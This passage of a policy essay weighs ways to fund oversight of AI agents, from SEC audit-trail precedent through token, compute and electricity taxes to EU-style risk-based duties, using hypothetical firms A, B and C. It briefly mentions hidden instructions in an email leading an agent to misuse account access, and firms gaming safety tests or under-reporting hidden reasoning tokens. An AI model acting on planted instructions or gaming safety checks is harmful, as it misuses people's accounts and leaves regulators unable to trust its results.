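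In August 2026 the SEC was considering a bigger change. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wrote that it might scrap the present arrangement and oversee trading directly, according to Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*. *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Doherty, 2026) describes the same idea as direct control of the database.

An industry-run system for AI could easily get incentives wrong in the same way. Suppose the leading developers jointly run a database of agents' actions and can pass the whole cost on to deployers. They could then add a $30 million feature at no cost to themselves. Having to pay a third of it, $10 million, would give them a reason to ask whether the feature is worth having. The cost estimates also need regular updates, because nobody has built such a database for AI and the first estimate could be as inaccurate as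 the SEC's.

### Proposals to tax tokens and computing

In 2026 American politicians and investors proposed many charges on AI, but mostly for purposes other than oversight. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on tokens, revenue, chips and electricity, among others. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, which is a reason to tax something other than profit.

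The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August, would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If a token's value is the price customers pay for it, this is in effect a tax on revenue. A and B would each owe $300 million, and C would owe $3 million.

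A flat charge per token would give a very different result. Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban suggested taxing commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens. At 50 cents, A would owe $500 million, B $50 million and C $250 million, which is two and a half times C's revenue. C sells its tokens for an average of 20 cents per million, so it would have to more than triple its prices or close. Cuban would exempt open-source models, which might save C, but those models handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, which would then go untaxed.

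In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on token taxes as a way to replace lost taxes on wages. They note that different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that the number also varies by language, so speakers of some languages could pay more for the same question. They add that developers could under-report token use, because outsiders can't see all the tokens a model uses in its hidden reasoning.

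Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check developers' figures against their own logs. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model produces its answers. They concede that researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two. They would also exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A charge for oversight could hardly include that exemption, which might leave out many of the agents with access to company accounts and patients' records.

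Computing may be easier to audit than tokens, but it is no better as a measure of harm. Irwin and colleagues note that a developer who halves the calculations behind an answer would halve the tax on it, even though the answer is the same. Electricity is easier still to measure. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour and is expected to raise $1.76 billion a year for uses such as public lands and affordable housing. Less than 6% of that would cover the $100 million oversight budget. But electricity use doesn't show whether an agent is moving money or writing poems, or whether a data centre is running AI or streaming films.

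Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package combines a tax on data centres with mandatory government access to frontier models before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

Faivre and Cen make the most direct case for taxing AI to pay for oversight. In their view, the tax can be based on whatever creates the need for oversight, such as the computing used to train frontier models, or high-risk uses. The rate should be no higher than needed to pay for that oversight. Their precedent is the fee that US tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. They also see a political advantage, since the US Senate can pass some tax laws with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But unless the law reserves the money for oversight, Congress can spend it on something else.

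Oversight needs far less money than dealing with the national debt. A charge of about a third of a cent per million tokens would raise $100 million a year at the 570 trillion tokens a week that Google's API and OpenRouter handle. Leddy reports that two Brookings economists, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, doubt that an AI tax would raise enough to deal with the debt, but that matters little for funding oversight.

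Even a small charge per token should exempt some tokens. Developers who pay by the token have a reason to use fewer, including those in the written reasoning that monitors read and those that a second model uses to check the first. A regulator could exempt the tokens used for screening, but that would add another definition for companies to dispute.

### Duties that follow the risk of each use

Firm B is the best argument for basing duties on risk. It uses the fewest tokens of the three, but a single mistake by one of its agents could cost a family its savings. The EU's AI Act largely takes this approach, so a recruitment tool from a start-up has much the same duties as one from a multinational, while a program that recommends songs has almost none. Small firms can file simpler documents, but they are not exempt from the duties.

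It is hard to decide which uses are risky. Suppose B declares that only 10 trillion of its 100 trillion tokens involve bank accounts, and that the rest come from agents reading manuals and summarising emails. If the regulator applies the twentyfold weighting only to those 10 trillion, B's bill falls from $57.1 million to $16.2 million. Even if B's declaration is true, an agent that reads an email containing hidden instructions can still misuse its access to an account, so the regulator would do better to count the agents with such access, or the payments they make.

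The AI Act also relies partly on companies' own judgement. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list can conclude that the system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as the provider documents its reasons. Random audits of such claims would discourage abuse, but the regulator needs staff who understand the systems. A list of risky uses also goes out of date quickly. For example, a company may connect an existing note-taking assistant to its payment system without anyone reconsidering the assistant's risk category.

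Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on safety, fairness or privacy tests. Unlike a fixed weight of twenty, this would reward a careful firm in a risky business. But they warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer.

They also doubt that a charge is suitable for every harm. A company that pays more because its system discriminates or exposes private data may treat the payment as permission to continue, and B could do the same. A bank customer who loses $20,000 gains nothing from B's larger contribution to the regulator's budget, so B should have to check risky payments before they go out, however much it contributes.
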